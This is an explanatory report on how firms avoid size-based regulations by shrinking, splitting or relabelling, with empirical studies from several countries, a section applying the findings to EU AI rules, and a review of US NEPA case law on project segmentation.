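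| Most profitable size | Cost of shrinking to 100 | Cost of splitting | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | €40,000 | €60,000 (two parts) | Shrink |
| 180 | €160,000 | €60,000 (two parts) | Split |
| 350 | €500,000 | €180,000 (four parts) | Split |
| 450 | €700,000 | €240,000 (five parts) | Comply |

If splitting were impossible, firms up to a size of 200 would shrink and larger ones would comply. When firms can split, those up to a size of 400 escape the rule, and most of them keep all their business. Splitting is worse for the people the rule protects, because a factory that shrinks usually pollutes less, while one that splits on paper pollutes as much as before with less supervision.

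In practice, a firm can usually shrink a little at low cost, but further reductions cost more. Many rules also impose costs that grow with size, which gives large firms a stronger reason to split than a fixed cost would.

### How economists measure bunching

Economists cannot observe the size a firm would have chosen without the rule, so they estimate a counterfactual distribution, the number of firms they would expect at each size if the threshold did not exist. They may fit a smooth curve to the numbers well away from the threshold and extend it across the sizes near it, or use data from years when the rule did not apply. They then compare this estimate with the actual numbers.

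| Firm size | Expected firms | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 90–100 | 100 | 145 | +45 |
| 100–110 | 90 | 55 | −35 |
| 110–120 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| 120–130 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

In this invented example, there are 45 extra firms just below the threshold and 45 missing above it. The shortage ends at a size of about 120, so for a firm that would have been that size, shrinking to 100 must cost about as much as complying. If shrinking costs the firm €40,000, complying must cost it about €40,000. Economists can estimate the cost of a regulation this way without asking companies, which have a reason to exaggerate it.

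The method assumes that nothing else would cause a jump at the threshold. That assumption can fail if another law uses the same threshold, or if firms like to report round figures. Researchers can check it by looking for bunching before the rule began, after it ended, or at similar sizes where no rule applies.

Bunching is also a better sign of firms shrinking than of firms splitting. A firm of size 120 that splits in half becomes two firms of size 60, which are too far below the threshold to add to the bunching. Splitting does leave another sign, because it adds more firms below the threshold than it removes from above.

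### Mines and companies that split

Indian mining leases show this imbalance. In September 2006 India tightened its environmental clearance process, which requires developers to get approval before building. It lowered the size above which mines had to hold a public hearing from 25 hectares to 5. Mines under 5 hectares needed no clearance until a Supreme Court ruling in 2012.

*Harnessing transparency initiatives to improve India's environmental clearance process* (Pande and Sudarshan, 2019) counts new mining leases by size, using the national register. Between 2006 and 2007, the yearly number of new leases of 5 to 15 hectares fell by 73, and the number of smaller ones rose by 242. Even if all 73 missing mines had covered 15 hectares and split in three, they would explain only 219 of the extra leases, and many were probably smaller. Some of the increase must therefore have come from elsewhere,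 perhaps from new businesses that chose a small plot from the start.

The number of leases above 15 hectares did not visibly change. Under the splitting model, this may be because a 20-hectare mine would need four or five leases to avoid the threshold. Splitting a smaller mine was probably easy, since redrawing a lease boundary does not require moving any machines.

There is some evidence that the harm rose. *Lease Splitting and Dirty Entrants* (Balietti, Page and colleagues, 2018) studied leases from 2000 to 2013 and also found bunching just below 5 hectares. Districts with a higher proportion of these small mines lost more forest per hectare leased. This suggests that many small mines were worse for forests than the same area in larger ones, although the districts that attracted small mines may have differed in other ways, such as having more forest to clear.

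The mines that stayed within the clearance process did not behave better either. Balietti and colleagues found that they started clearing forest earlier than mines had before the reform. In Pande and Sudarshan's sample, mines that applied after the reform were 19 percentage points more likely to clear land illegally before they had approval, though this was a trend over time and the reform may not have caused it. The extra public hearings had no measurable effect on pollution or forests, but that comparison included only 134 mines and could easily have missed a real effect. It is therefore hard to say how much protection neighbours lost when a mine avoided the process.

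Japanese companies split to avoid a much smaller cost. Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989. A business normally owed the tax it charged customers minus the tax it paid on purchases. Businesses with sales below 500 million yen a year (about $3.3 million) could use a simpler method, which in most industries assumed that purchases were 80% of sales, so they owed 0.6% of sales. A company whose purchases were really 65% of sales would have owed 1.05% under the normal method. If its sales were just under the limit, the simpler method saved it about 2.3 million yen ($15,000) a year. A company with twice those sales could save twice as much by splitting in half.

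*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2006) compared the sales of nearly 15,000 companies in corporate groups in 1988 and 1990. The share of companies with sales close to the eligibility threshold rose by 12.4%, while the share with sales between about 570 million and 990 million yen fell. Companies in that higher range had the most to gain from splitting, because both halves would qualify for the simpler method. Changes in the companies' industry, age and other characteristics explained very little of the rise near the threshold.

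To find out whether companies had really split, Onji looked at the subsidiaries these groups founded. The tax influenced an estimated 10.7% to 12.7% of new subsidiaries between July 1988, when companies already expected it, and March 1991. A saving of $10,000 to $25,000 a year per company was enough to prompt a split, though mainly in smaller groups. Most of the response came within 18 months of the tax taking effect. Groups commonly separated their transport divisions, which could run fairly independently of production.

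The trucking group S-Line founded a subsidiary in November 1988 that shared an address, a telephone number and a company representative with an existing one. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold. The group founded another subsidiary in 1990 and merged it into the older one in 1994, after the government had reduced the tax advantage. The timing suggests that tax was the motive.

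Splitting cost the Japanese government only about 22 billion yen in 1990, or 3.4% of the total it lost through its generous treatment of small businesses. Most of that total came from businesses that were small anyway. Japan had provisions against tax-motivated splitting, but companies could easily arrange their ownership to avoid them.

The evidence is less precise in Spain, where environmental review covers many kinds of projects and developers can divide them in many ways. Enríquez de Salamanca (2016), in *Project splitting in environmental impact assessment*, argues that splitting is much more common than people generally accept. The paper draws on laws, court cases, published research and professional practice rather than a count of projects, so it doesn't estimate how often developers avoid review or how much harm results. It also describes developers splitting projects for reasons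 other than escaping review altogether. Studies that count projects below a threshold would miss a developer whose parts all undergo review.

### Farms and factories that stayed small

Many firms choose their size with the threshold in mind when they open, so they never need to shrink or split. American hog farms are a well-known example. Under the Clean Water Act, farms with more than 2,500 hogs face stricter rules on manure, which the government tightened in 2003. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), one hog produces about 1.4 gallons of manure a day. A farm at the threshold therefore produces about 3,500 gallons a day, and having one hog fewer would make almost no difference to the nearest river.

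The US agriculture department's Economic Research Service compared the farm censuses of 2002 and 2007. In 2002, the number of farms varied smoothly across the size threshold for environmental regulation, but by 2007 it dropped sharply there. Sneeringer and Key (2011), in *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations*, used a regression-discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at the threshold, and found that avoidance came mainly from new farms that opened just below it. An estimated 8% of potentially regulated farms near the threshold avoided the rules, and up to 23% did in some states.

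It is less clear whether water pollution rose. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, linked records of Iowa hog farms to river monitors and found that the 2003 rules reduced ammonia downstream of large farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. A farm that stays under the size threshold therefore avoids rules that have some effect. Palandri found that one more livestock operation in an Iowa drainage area raised phosphorus downstream by 6%, and detected pollution even from farms too small to need a federal permit.

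But pollution also grew with herd size. A farmer who stops at 2,400 hogs instead of 4,000 probably pollutes less, even without the stricter rules. Total pollution could still rise if other farmers open small farms to meet the same demand for pork.

California's carbon market produced a similar pattern among new entrants. The state exempts firms that emit less than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from buying permits. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, compared emissions in 2011, before the market began, with those in 2013 and found a new cluster just below the line. The cluster disappeared when Oumarou kept only firms that were already in the 2011 data. Existing plants had already paid for their equipment, while new ones could choose cleaner or smaller equipment from the start. (A firm counts as new here if it was missing from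 the 2011 data, so a change in which small firms reported their emissions could look like entry too.)

In this case, the exemption probably did little damage to the climate. Exempt firms made up about 40% of firms but produced only 1.12% of emissions. The number of firms below a threshold can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm they do.

Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory becomes a "major source", with stricter standards and more frequent permit renewals, if it has the potential to emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year. The threshold is 25 tons in areas with extremely poor air quality and 10 tons in a Californian district. Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025), in *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, collected permit data on 46,348 facilities, nearly half of them in Illinois, and found bunching at all three thresholds. Because the bunching moves with the legal threshold, ordinary engineering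 is unlikely to explain it.

In their model, the smallest plant for which becoming a major source is worthwhile has potential emissions of about 124 tons. Apart from random variation, plants that would otherwise fall between 100 and 124 tons stay at the 100-ton threshold.

Ozaltun and colleagues conclude that many large firms shrink to avoid regulation. They can do this in several ways, because potential emissions depend on a plant's design, its pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. A factory might install a better filter, which helps its neighbours, or accept a ban on night shifts it never planned to run, which changes only the permit. Plants near the threshold emitted only about a fifth of their potential, so many could probably accept such a limit at little cost.

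The figure comes from a detailed engineering analysis of each unit, which makes it difficult, but not impossible, to manipulate. Ozaltun and colleagues test for manipulation by comparing permitted with actual emissions. They also find that enforcement is 0.5 standard deviations stronger for major sources, so a plant that stays below the threshold gets less attention from inspectors. They have not yet published estimates of the overall effect on welfare, and it is too early to say whether the threshold leaves the air cleaner or dirtier than a uniform rule would.

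### When bunching is weak or missing

Some firms change the figure the law measures without changing their operations. Since 2002, American listed companies have had to hire an outside auditor to check their internal financial controls, but those with a public float (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million are exempt. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2021) found that companies bunched below this line and below two others, at $25 million and $700 million. Companies near the lines mostly replaced shares with debt. They did not shrink their business or sell more shares to insiders.

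Firms did not bunch at these thresholds before the rules existed or after they ended, which is good evidence that the rules caused the bunching. Ewens and colleagues estimate from the amount of bunching that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value.

Dharmapala (2022), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, also found bunching at $75 million after 2002, but it was modest, occurred mostly between 2003 and 2009, and had almost disappeared by 2010–15. On this evidence, complying with the rules may cost less than many companies say.

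The two studies agree that some companies responded, but the main difficulty is working out from that response what the rules cost. To convert bunching into dollars, Ewens and colleagues need an estimate of what it costs a company to carry more debt than it would like. Dharmapala points out that nobody can observe the cost of managing public float, so economists can't infer the cost of the rules from bunching alone. In the earlier numerical example, an economist who thought each lost unit of size cost €500 instead of €2,000 would estimate the cost of the rule at €10,000 instead of €40,000, using the same firms. Neither estimate of bunching shows whether investors lost money because fewer companies had their controls audited.

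Vietnamese firms adjusted without bunching. Under a labour code in force since May 2013, firms with 10 or more employees must file internal work rules with the authorities. Only paid workers with formal contracts count towards the 10. The government also raised the fine for failing to file from 1 million dong to between 5 million and 10 million dong (roughly $240 to $475).

In *The Cost of Non-Compliance*, Naugler (2026) found no bunching below 10 formal employees after the change, using surveys of about 2,500 manufacturers from every second year between 2005 and 2015. Firms just below the threshold relied more on unpaid workers, who did not count toward it. Firms just above it registered with the government but continued to use workers without formal contracts. Firms may have kept their formal staff partly because even a $475 fine could be less than a good worker adds to profit in a year.

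Naugler concludes that the policy changed the form of informal work without reducing it. The study shows that a smooth distribution is weak evidence of compliance, because a researcher who looked only at the number of formal employees would have seen no response. It does not measure whether conditions worsened for the people without contracts.

Measuring bunching can also miss the effects of a threshold that has existed for many years. Until 2009, Finnish firms whose equipment and buildings lost more than €50,500 in book value a year paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher than smaller firms. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that this reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18%. The reduction extended to firms more than eight times the size of the threshold.

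The effect of a threshold builds up over time because a firm that holds back this year starts next year smaller. Suppose that each year 10% of small firms become large and 10% of large firms become small, so that in the long run half of all firms are large. If the threshold deters a fifth of the small firms that would have grown, only 8% of small firms become large each year. The share of large firms then settles at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or about 44%. Bunching studies miss many of these lost large firms because they examine firms near the threshold, and many of the lost firms would have been far above it by now.

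The Finnish tax therefore harmed firms by slowing their growth. Jysmä and colleagues estimate that it reduced employment, capital and value added by about 10% in the firms it affected. A standard comparison of firms above and below the threshold would have found almost no effect, because some firms that seemed unaffected were small only because of the tax.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies looked at AI developers, so any application to them is inference. The percentages can't be used to estimate how many hiring tools a provider would divide or redescribe, because the 8% for hog farms is a share of farms near the threshold and the 10.7% to 12.7% for Japan is a share of new subsidiaries. The conditions under which firms responded are more useful.

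The EU does not use size to decide which AI systems are high-risk, so products such as hiring tools cannot bunch just below a size threshold. The closest equivalent to bunching would be more claims for the Article 6(3) exemption in the EU database than expected without avoidance. Researchers could estimate the expected number by asking independent experts to classify a random sample of products without knowing the providers' decisions. If the experts exempted 20% and the providers exempted 35%, the excess would be 15 percentage points.

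Some of that excess would be honest disagreement, especially over products such as CV summarisers. Avoidance would be a better explanation if the excess were largest where the duties cost most to meet, for example among biometric systems, whose assessment may involve an outside body. As the Vietnamese results suggest, a low number of claims would not prove that providers were complying, because some might have relabelled their products instead.

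The effect of the duties' start date is easier to measure. The exemption for systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 creates a notch in time. Unusually many launches in November 2027, followed by very few in the new year, would be evidence that providers had brought their releases forward. Researchers would probably have to collect launch dates from company announcements. They would also need to account for ordinary reasons to launch in November, perhaps by comparing the figures with November launches in other years and in countries without such a deadline.

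Compute thresholds are based on size, but outsiders cannot yet measure training compute precisely enough to detect bunching. When Onji smoothed the Japanese data so heavily that each estimate drew on companies with sales from 255 million to 977 million yen, the bunching disappeared. That range is roughly a factor of two either side of the threshold, about as wide as the typical error in outside estimates of training compute.

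Splitting may be cheaper for software than for most of the businesses in these studies, because a developer can sell two modules separately without building a second factory. Suppose the high-risk duties cost €200,000 a year and each extra product costs €30,000 to maintain and sell. A developer could divide its system into as many as seven parts and still save money. Shrinking would be less attractive than splitting if it meant removing the ranking feature that customers pay for. However, nobody appears to have measured what it costs to split an AI product for legal reasons.

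Splitting a project reduces its size, but it doesn't necessarily remove a high-risk function. Half of a 9-hectare mine is under 5 hectares, but a hiring tool with its parser removed still ranks people. If a product has one plainly high-risk component, such as a ranker, its developer would have to relabel or drop that component to avoid the rules. The low cost of splitting may therefore matter less for such products than the simple formula suggests.

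The findings on new entrants may not fully apply to software either. Farms and power plants are expensive to rebuild, which helps explain why existing ones didn't change. A software company can redesign an old product in a few months, so established providers may respond as readily as new ones. New companies still have an advantage because they can choose their modules, contracts and sales material before any customer depends on them. If most avoidance happens at this stage, an authority that looks only for products changed after the rules began will miss it.

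## The US rule against segmenting projects in environmental review

Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the main American law on environmental review, has required a full study of federal projects whose effects are "significant". The agency in charge of a project decides whether they are, with no numerical threshold like those that applied to India's mines and America's hog farms. An agency can still avoid the full study by dividing a project into smaller ones, a practice lawyers call segmentation or piecemealing. For about fifty years, opponents of roads, pipelines and logging have argued in court that several small projects were really one.

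### How NEPA works

NEPA covers a project only if a federal agency takes some action on it. The agency may be building something itself, such as a road through a national forest, or giving a private company the permit or money it needs. The agency then has to decide how much to study.

If the agency has found that projects of this kind are normally harmless, the agency can rely on that finding, known as a categorical exclusion. In less clear cases, it writes an environmental assessment, a short document that helps it decide whether the effects would be significant. If they would be, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement, which examines the effects in detail and compares the project with alternatives. Otherwise, it issues a finding of no significant impact and may go ahead.

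A full statement can take a lot of work. The one for an 88-mile railway in Utah ran to more than 3,600 pages, including its technical reports, according to Danko, Hernandez and Wagner's *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*.

NEPA lets an agency approve a harmful project once it has properly studied the damage, so an agency that avoids the full environmental impact statement escapes a duty to investigate and explain rather than a ban. That duty can still change what the agency builds, because comparing alternatives may reveal a less harmful route while there is time to choose it.

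### Why dividing a project avoids the full study

Suppose a new highway would clear 600 acres of woodland. If the agency reviews it as five sections that each clear 120 acres, it may find that no section has a significant effect. Nobody then studies the loss of all 600 acres. For animals that need a large unbroken forest, that loss could be much worse than five separate losses of 120 acres.

Dividing the highway also limits later choices. Once four sections are built, the fifth has to start where the fourth ends, even if that means crossing a wetland. A thorough study of the fifth section would come too late to move the whole road.

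But there are good reasons to build in stages. Funding may arrive gradually, demand may grow, and an agency can't study a route that nobody has chosen. Courts therefore needed ways to tell a sensible stage from an artificial one.

### Independent utility and logical end points

The Federal Highway Administration's regulations set out the test for roads. The project under review must connect logical end points and be long enough for a broad look at its environmental effects. It must have independent utility, meaning it would be usable and worth its cost even without other transport improvements in the area. It also must not restrict the choice of alternatives for later improvements.

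Courts have used similar factors for other kinds of project. In *Taxpayers Watchdog, Inc. v. Stanley* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided a case about the Los Angeles subway. The local transit authority had planned an 18.6-mile line, and the federal transit agency had approved a full impact statement for it. In 1984 the federal government cut its funding for local transit, so the authority asked for money to build only the first four miles. The agency wrote a short assessment of those four miles and found no significant impact. After a methane explosion near the planned route in 1985, Congress barred federal funds for the subway unless it avoided the risk zone. By 1986 the authority was considering four ways to extend the four-mile line.

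A taxpayers' group argued that the agency should have reviewed the whole future system together. The court disagreed, relying on four factors:

- The four miles had logical end points.
- They had substantial independent utility.
- They did not rule out alternatives for the rest of the system.
- They did not irretrievably commit federal money to an extension.

The line would connect the main railway station with bus and light rail routes, and cut travel time across the business district by a quarter. The judges accepted that the authority had always seen it as the first part of a larger project, but it would be worth building even if the rest was never built.

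The earlier impact statement had already covered these four miles, and the challengers did not dispute its quality, so the ruling gives weaker support to an agency that has never studied the whole project.

In the same year, the court also upheld the separate review of road works on an interstate highway near Washington. Environmental Law Reporter's *Coalition on Sensible Transp. v. Dole* summarises the decision. The highway agency had left several interchange projects and a spur to the ring road out of that review. The court found that the main works had independent utility without the spur, and that the interchanges would serve significant purposes of their own.

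The test works well for finding out whether a developer could sensibly stop after one stage. It is less useful for judging the combined damage from all the stages, because a road built in five sections could destroy a forest even if each section is useful on its own.

### Connected actions

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House body, issued *Regulations for Implementing the Procedural Provisions of the National Environmental Policy Act* (1978) to tell all federal agencies how to apply NEPA. The regulations required agencies to consider "connected actions" together. Actions were connected if one triggered another, if one could not proceed unless another happened first or at the same time, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

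According to Hapke (1985), *Thomas v. Peterson* was the first appeals court ruling on this rule. The case concerned a logging road in Idaho and was decided in 1985 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The ruling describes how the US Forest Service divided its plans. In February 1981, the agency found that a gravel road into a roadless part of the Nezperce National Forest would have no significant impact. Its assessment left out the timber sales the road was meant to make possible. It approved the first sale in November 1981 and another in June 1982, and assessed a third, considering each sale alone. It wrote no impact statement for any of them.

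The lower court had accepted this approach because it thought a joint study would require "needless speculation" about the sales. That argument was weak because the Forest Service approved the first sale less than ten months after the road. The appeals court ordered a single impact statement for the road and the sales. *Thomas v. Peterson*, a case summary from the association of state highway officials (AASHTO), quotes the judges as saying that the sales could not proceed without the road, and that "the road would not be built but for the contemplated timber sales." The judges also cited a letter in which the Forest Service said that upcoming sales depended on early completion of parts of the road.

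In Idaho, the road and the timber sales depended on each other, so the connection was clear. A road that also served ranchers and fire crews might have been worth building without any logging, which would have given it a good claim to independent utility. The timber sales would still have depended on the road. The 1978 wording could cover this one-way dependence too, so the connected-action rule was potentially broader than the highway test.

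### Proposals pending at the same time

Separate projects can also harm the same place without depending on each other. Ten coal mines, for example, may each be profitable alone and still drain the same river. In 1976, the Supreme Court considered this problem in a case where the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sought an impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. Federal and state bodies were studying several development scenarios for Montana, Wyoming, Nebraska and the Dakotas, but no agency had proposed a plan for the region. Environmental Law Reporter's *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976) reports that NEPA did not require a regional statement without a regional proposal.

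The government won, but the opinion contained a principle that the government's opponents could use later. An agency must consider proposals together if they are pending before it at the same time and have cumulative or synergistic effects on a region. Effects are synergistic when their combined effect is greater than the sum of the separate ones.

The word "pending" is an important limit. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit upheld separate reviews of two connecting railway lines in Wyoming's coal country because the agency had approved one before the company proposed the other (Environmental Law Reporter, *Mobil Oil Corp. v. Interstate Commerce Comm'n*, 1982). An agency can hardly review a plan that does not exist, but a developer could exploit this limit by withholding its later plans until the first is approved.

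The 1978 regulations partly dealt with this through a separate duty to consider cumulative impacts. An agency reviewing one project had to add that project's effects to those of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carried them out, though this duty did not require it to review them all in a single study.

A logging dispute in Washington State shows the difference. The Forest Service had been planning thinning, logging and other restoration work across 79,682 acres. A wildfire burned part of the area in 2021, so the agency reduced the project by 69% and created a second one for the burned land. Danko and colleagues report that in 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the agency's analysis but faulted it for not considering the two projects' combined effects. The fire was a good reason to divide the work, but it did not reduce those combined effects.

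### Physical, functional and financial links

The most detailed ruling against segmentation is the D.C. Circuit's *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). Tennessee Gas wanted to upgrade the eastern part of a pipeline running from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It submitted four proposals to the Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate gas pipelines. Together, the four projects added a second, larger pipe along the whole stretch.

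| Project | New pipe | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line | About 130 miles | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | 6.8 miles | Application November 2010 |
| Northeast Upgrade | 40 miles | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 |
| MPP | 7.9 miles | Application December 2011 |

FERC assessed the Northeast Upgrade without considering the other three projects and found no significant impact. Environmental groups said that the Northeast Upgrade alone cleared 265 acres of forest, and that the four projects together permanently deforested 628 acres.

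The court held that FERC should have considered the four projects together because they were physically and functionally linked. The new sections filled the gaps in one continuous line, and gas entered at one end and passed through every section before it left. Nobody could buy gas from the Northeast Upgrade alone.

Tennessee Gas's own application showed the financial link between the projects. The company had calculated its price for the Northeast Upgrade using the costs and capacity of both that project and the 300 Line project. It also told FERC that the earlier, more expensive work had made the later work cheap. The capacity figures fit this account. The 300 Line project added about 2,700 dekatherms of gas a day for each mile of new pipe (a dekatherm is roughly 1,000 cubic feet), while the Northeast Upgrade added about 15,900. Better compressors accounted for some of the gain, but an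 isolated 40-mile pipe would not have achieved that gain.

FERC argued that each project had independent utility because each had its own customers, who had signed contracts for the extra capacity. The judges pointed out that FERC's policy required such contracts before a company could expand a pipeline. If contracts were enough, the company could have divided the work into hundred-yard sections and sold the extra capacity from each one.

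FERC also said that one end point was no more logical than another, and relied on the ruling about the highway near Washington. In that case, 45% of the traffic neither began nor ended its journey at the ring road, so it was hard to say where the project should stop. The court had also noted that every part of a road network helps the others, and that if this alone made them one project, no road could have independent utility. The pipeline was different because it had no exits or branches along the way.

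Timing also mattered, because FERC was reviewing the Northeast Upgrade while the first project was under construction and, at various times, while the other two applications were pending. The judges said that a gap of ten years would have supported treating the projects as independent. They did not say how long a gap would be enough, so a company might avoid the rule by waiting. But a company with customers ready to pay would usually lose a lot of sales if it waited several years to avoid an impact statement.

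Tennessee Gas said it had not known at the start that it would replace the whole line. "That may be so," the court answered, but FERC knew about the connections by the time it reviewed the third project. The challengers therefore did not have to prove that anyone had divided the work to avoid review. This approach is much easier to enforce than a test based on why someone divided a project, because pipe maps, price calculations and application dates are easier to obtain than evidence of a company's motives.

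The remedy was much less impressive. The court sent the case back to FERC in June 2014, but the company had built the projects between 2010 and 2013, and a new study could not restore the forest or move the pipe. Judge Brown of the D.C. Circuit joined only the part of the ruling on cumulative impacts and questioned the practical effect of the segmentation ruling so late.

### The written rule and its removal

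The 1978 regulations also addressed splitting and relabelling directly. They listed factors for deciding whether effects were significant. Under one of them, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), an agency could not avoid significance by "terming an action temporary or by breaking it down into small component parts". For example, an agency could not avoid a full statement by calling a road temporary when it expected to renew the permit every year.

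The sentence was useful because it stopped an agency from answering a challenge just by showing that each part was small. It did not explain how to recognise the parts of a single action. For that, challengers relied mainly on the connected-action rule and the court decisions.

CEQ revised its regulations comprehensively for the first time in *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* (2020). It replaced the list of factors that had contained this sentence with a more flexible provision, as LexBlog explained at the time. It also repealed the separate definition of cumulative impacts, according to *After Cumulative Effects* (Paterson, 2026). The Biden administration restored the duty to consider cumulative effects in 2022 and kept it in a 2024 revision.

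On 20 January 2025 President Trump removed the basis for all of these rules by revoking a 1977 executive order that had authorised CEQ to issue binding regulations. On 25 February CEQ published a rule withdrawing every version of its NEPA regulations, effective 11 April. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made that rule final without changes and took effect on 8 January 2026.

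NEPA itself remains in force, as do individual agencies' procedures. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) cites the highway regulations as an example of an agency's own protection against segmentation. The principle about pending proposals also survives, at least in theory, because the Supreme Court announced it before the 1978 regulations existed. The pipeline ruling is more vulnerable because the court criticised FERC for failing even to cite the connected-action rule, which no longer exists.

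### Separate projects after Seven County

On 29 May 2025, between the two steps of the withdrawal, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned the Utah railway, which would connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national rail network. The federal Surface Transportation Board had studied the line's construction and operation, but had not studied in detail the extra oil drilling at one end or the refining at the other. An appeals court had found this inadequate and cancelled the Board's approval.

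The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, as SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records. Under the majority opinion, an agency does not have to study the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from the one it is considering, even if those effects are foreseeable. It also does not have to study projects it has no authority over, and the Board regulates railways, not oil wells or refineries. Three justices agreed with the result but relied more narrowly on the limits of the Board's powers.

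The majority also told courts to defer to agencies. A court should accept the "manageable line" an agency draws around its study if that line falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness", according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Decision in Seven County Advances Permitting Reform*. Even if the study is flawed, the court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to believe the agency might have rejected the project after a better study.

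Nobody had divided the railway in this case, so the Court did not have to decide a segmentation claim. The ruling still affects such claims because much now depends on whether work counts as one project or two. Kranz and Perls treat that as a factual question on which courts will defer to the agency. An agency that divides one project can therefore call the missing part a separate project and ask the court to accept its judgment.

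The opinion leaves an exception for projects that are "interrelated and close in time and place", such as a ski resort and the housing a developer builds next door at the same time. These may count as a single project within the agency's authority. An agency must still consider distant effects of the project itself, such as pollution that flows down a river and kills fish many miles away.

*A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion*, a commentary on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that the housing in the ski resort example was outside the federal agency's authority. The example comes from a 1989 case in which the resort would have been on federal land but the housing on private land, under state and local regulation. The majority nonetheless used it to illustrate a single project within the agency's authority, so it is unclear whether closely connected projects can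 still escape joint review because different bodies regulate them. The commentary argues that the Court needed some exception for closely connected projects, since agencies could otherwise divide projects freely.

The Idaho road and timber sales would probably still count as one project, because the same agency controlled both in the same forest and approved them within months of each other. The four pipeline projects also fit the exception well, but a judge would now start from FERC's view that they were separate and ask whether that view was reasonable. FERC might still lose because its 2014 explanation was so poor, but it could well win with a better explanation for the same division.

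### How segmentation claims have fared

Danko and colleagues counted 32 federal appeals court decisions on NEPA in 2025. Four involved segmentation claims, and the challengers lost all four.

| Case | What the challengers wanted included | Why they lost |
|---|---|---|
| *Okeelanta v. Army Corps of Engineers* | Wider regional activities | The effects depended on other parties' independent decisions |
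| *Sierra Club v. FERC* (145 F.4th 74) | A related facility under state authority | FERC did not authorise that facility |
| *Sierra Club v. FERC* (153 F.4th 1295) | A gas turbine at a power plant | FERC had no jurisdiction over the turbine |
| *Gas Transmission Northwest v. FERC* | Replacement compressors on a pipeline | FERC reasonably treated them as independent projects |

The court decided *Okeelanta* before *Seven County* and the other three cases after it. In both *Sierra Club* cases, the challengers lost because FERC did not control the other facility, even though it was physically connected to the project under review. In the turbine case, the court also found it reasonable for FERC to assume that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, would build the turbine whether or not FERC approved the pipeline.

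In *Gas Transmission Northwest*, FERC left previously approved compressor replacements out of its review of a pipeline expansion. The court accepted that the replacements and the expansion were separate projects, not two phases of one. The case is the most useful comparison with the 2014 pipeline ruling because the decision did not rest on a lack of authority. The facts may have been better for FERC than in 2014, but the judges also gave it more discretion to decide where one project ended.

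The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in a 2026 case about an Arizona mine, according to O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins. The court held that the Forest Service did not have to evaluate a separate housing development together with the mine.

Agencies have been winning most NEPA cases of every kind. Danko and colleagues put the agencies' success rate at 71% for 2025 as a whole and 92% for the decisions after *Seven County*. Neither figure shows how often agencies divide projects improperly, because the count covers only disputes that reached an appeals court, and opponents may now drop claims they would once have brought. Four segmentation cases are also too few to show a trend, although three losses for challengers after *Seven County* are what one would expect from its instructions that courts defer to agencies.

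We can learn little from these cases about the procedures agencies have been writing since CEQ withdrew its regulations. CEQ told agencies to use the 2020 version of those regulations as a model and to avoid the concept of cumulative effects. As O'Connor and colleagues point out, agencies have to complete reviews under the new procedures before anyone can challenge them in court. In the meantime, protection against segmentation may vary between agencies. A highway agency with a written independent utility test has less freedom to segment projects than an agency whose procedures don't cover related projects.

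### Delay and combined effects

The main criticism of broad environmental review is that it delays useful projects. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority in *Seven County*, complained that courts had turned a "legislative acorn" into a "judicial oak" that hindered construction, according to The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). In its *Fact Sheet* (2020), CEQ had similarly blamed complicated regulations for excessive paperwork and litigation. Politicians in both parties share the concern, and President Biden signed amendments in 2023 that shortened many reviews.

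*Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen*, by Driggs, Thomas and Granier, says that NEPA delays and litigation held up production at the Kensington gold mine in Alaska for 17 years. Two of the three represented a mining association in *Seven County*, and the third has represented a mine developer. That is a serious delay, but one mine cannot show how long reviews usually take, or how much of that time comes from studying related projects together.

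Appeals are fairly rare. Danko and colleagues found an average of 23 appeals court decisions a year between 2006 and 2024. That figure understates the burden, because it leaves out cases that ended in lower courts and agencies may write longer studies to protect themselves from lawsuits that never come. Kranz and Perls warn that cutting reviews short could also cause delay, if people who lose their chance to comment sue or oppose the project in other ways.

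Supporters of broader reviews answer the argument about delay by saying that narrow reviews can hide the largest effects. Paterson uses the Keystone XL oil pipeline as an example. The State Department had to approve only the part that crossed the border from Canada, but in a 2014 study it estimated that oil from the Canadian tar sands caused about 17% more emissions over its life cycle than average American crude. It also considered the combined emissions from Keystone XL and another pipeline. Paterson argues that this analysis would have been optional under *Seven County*.

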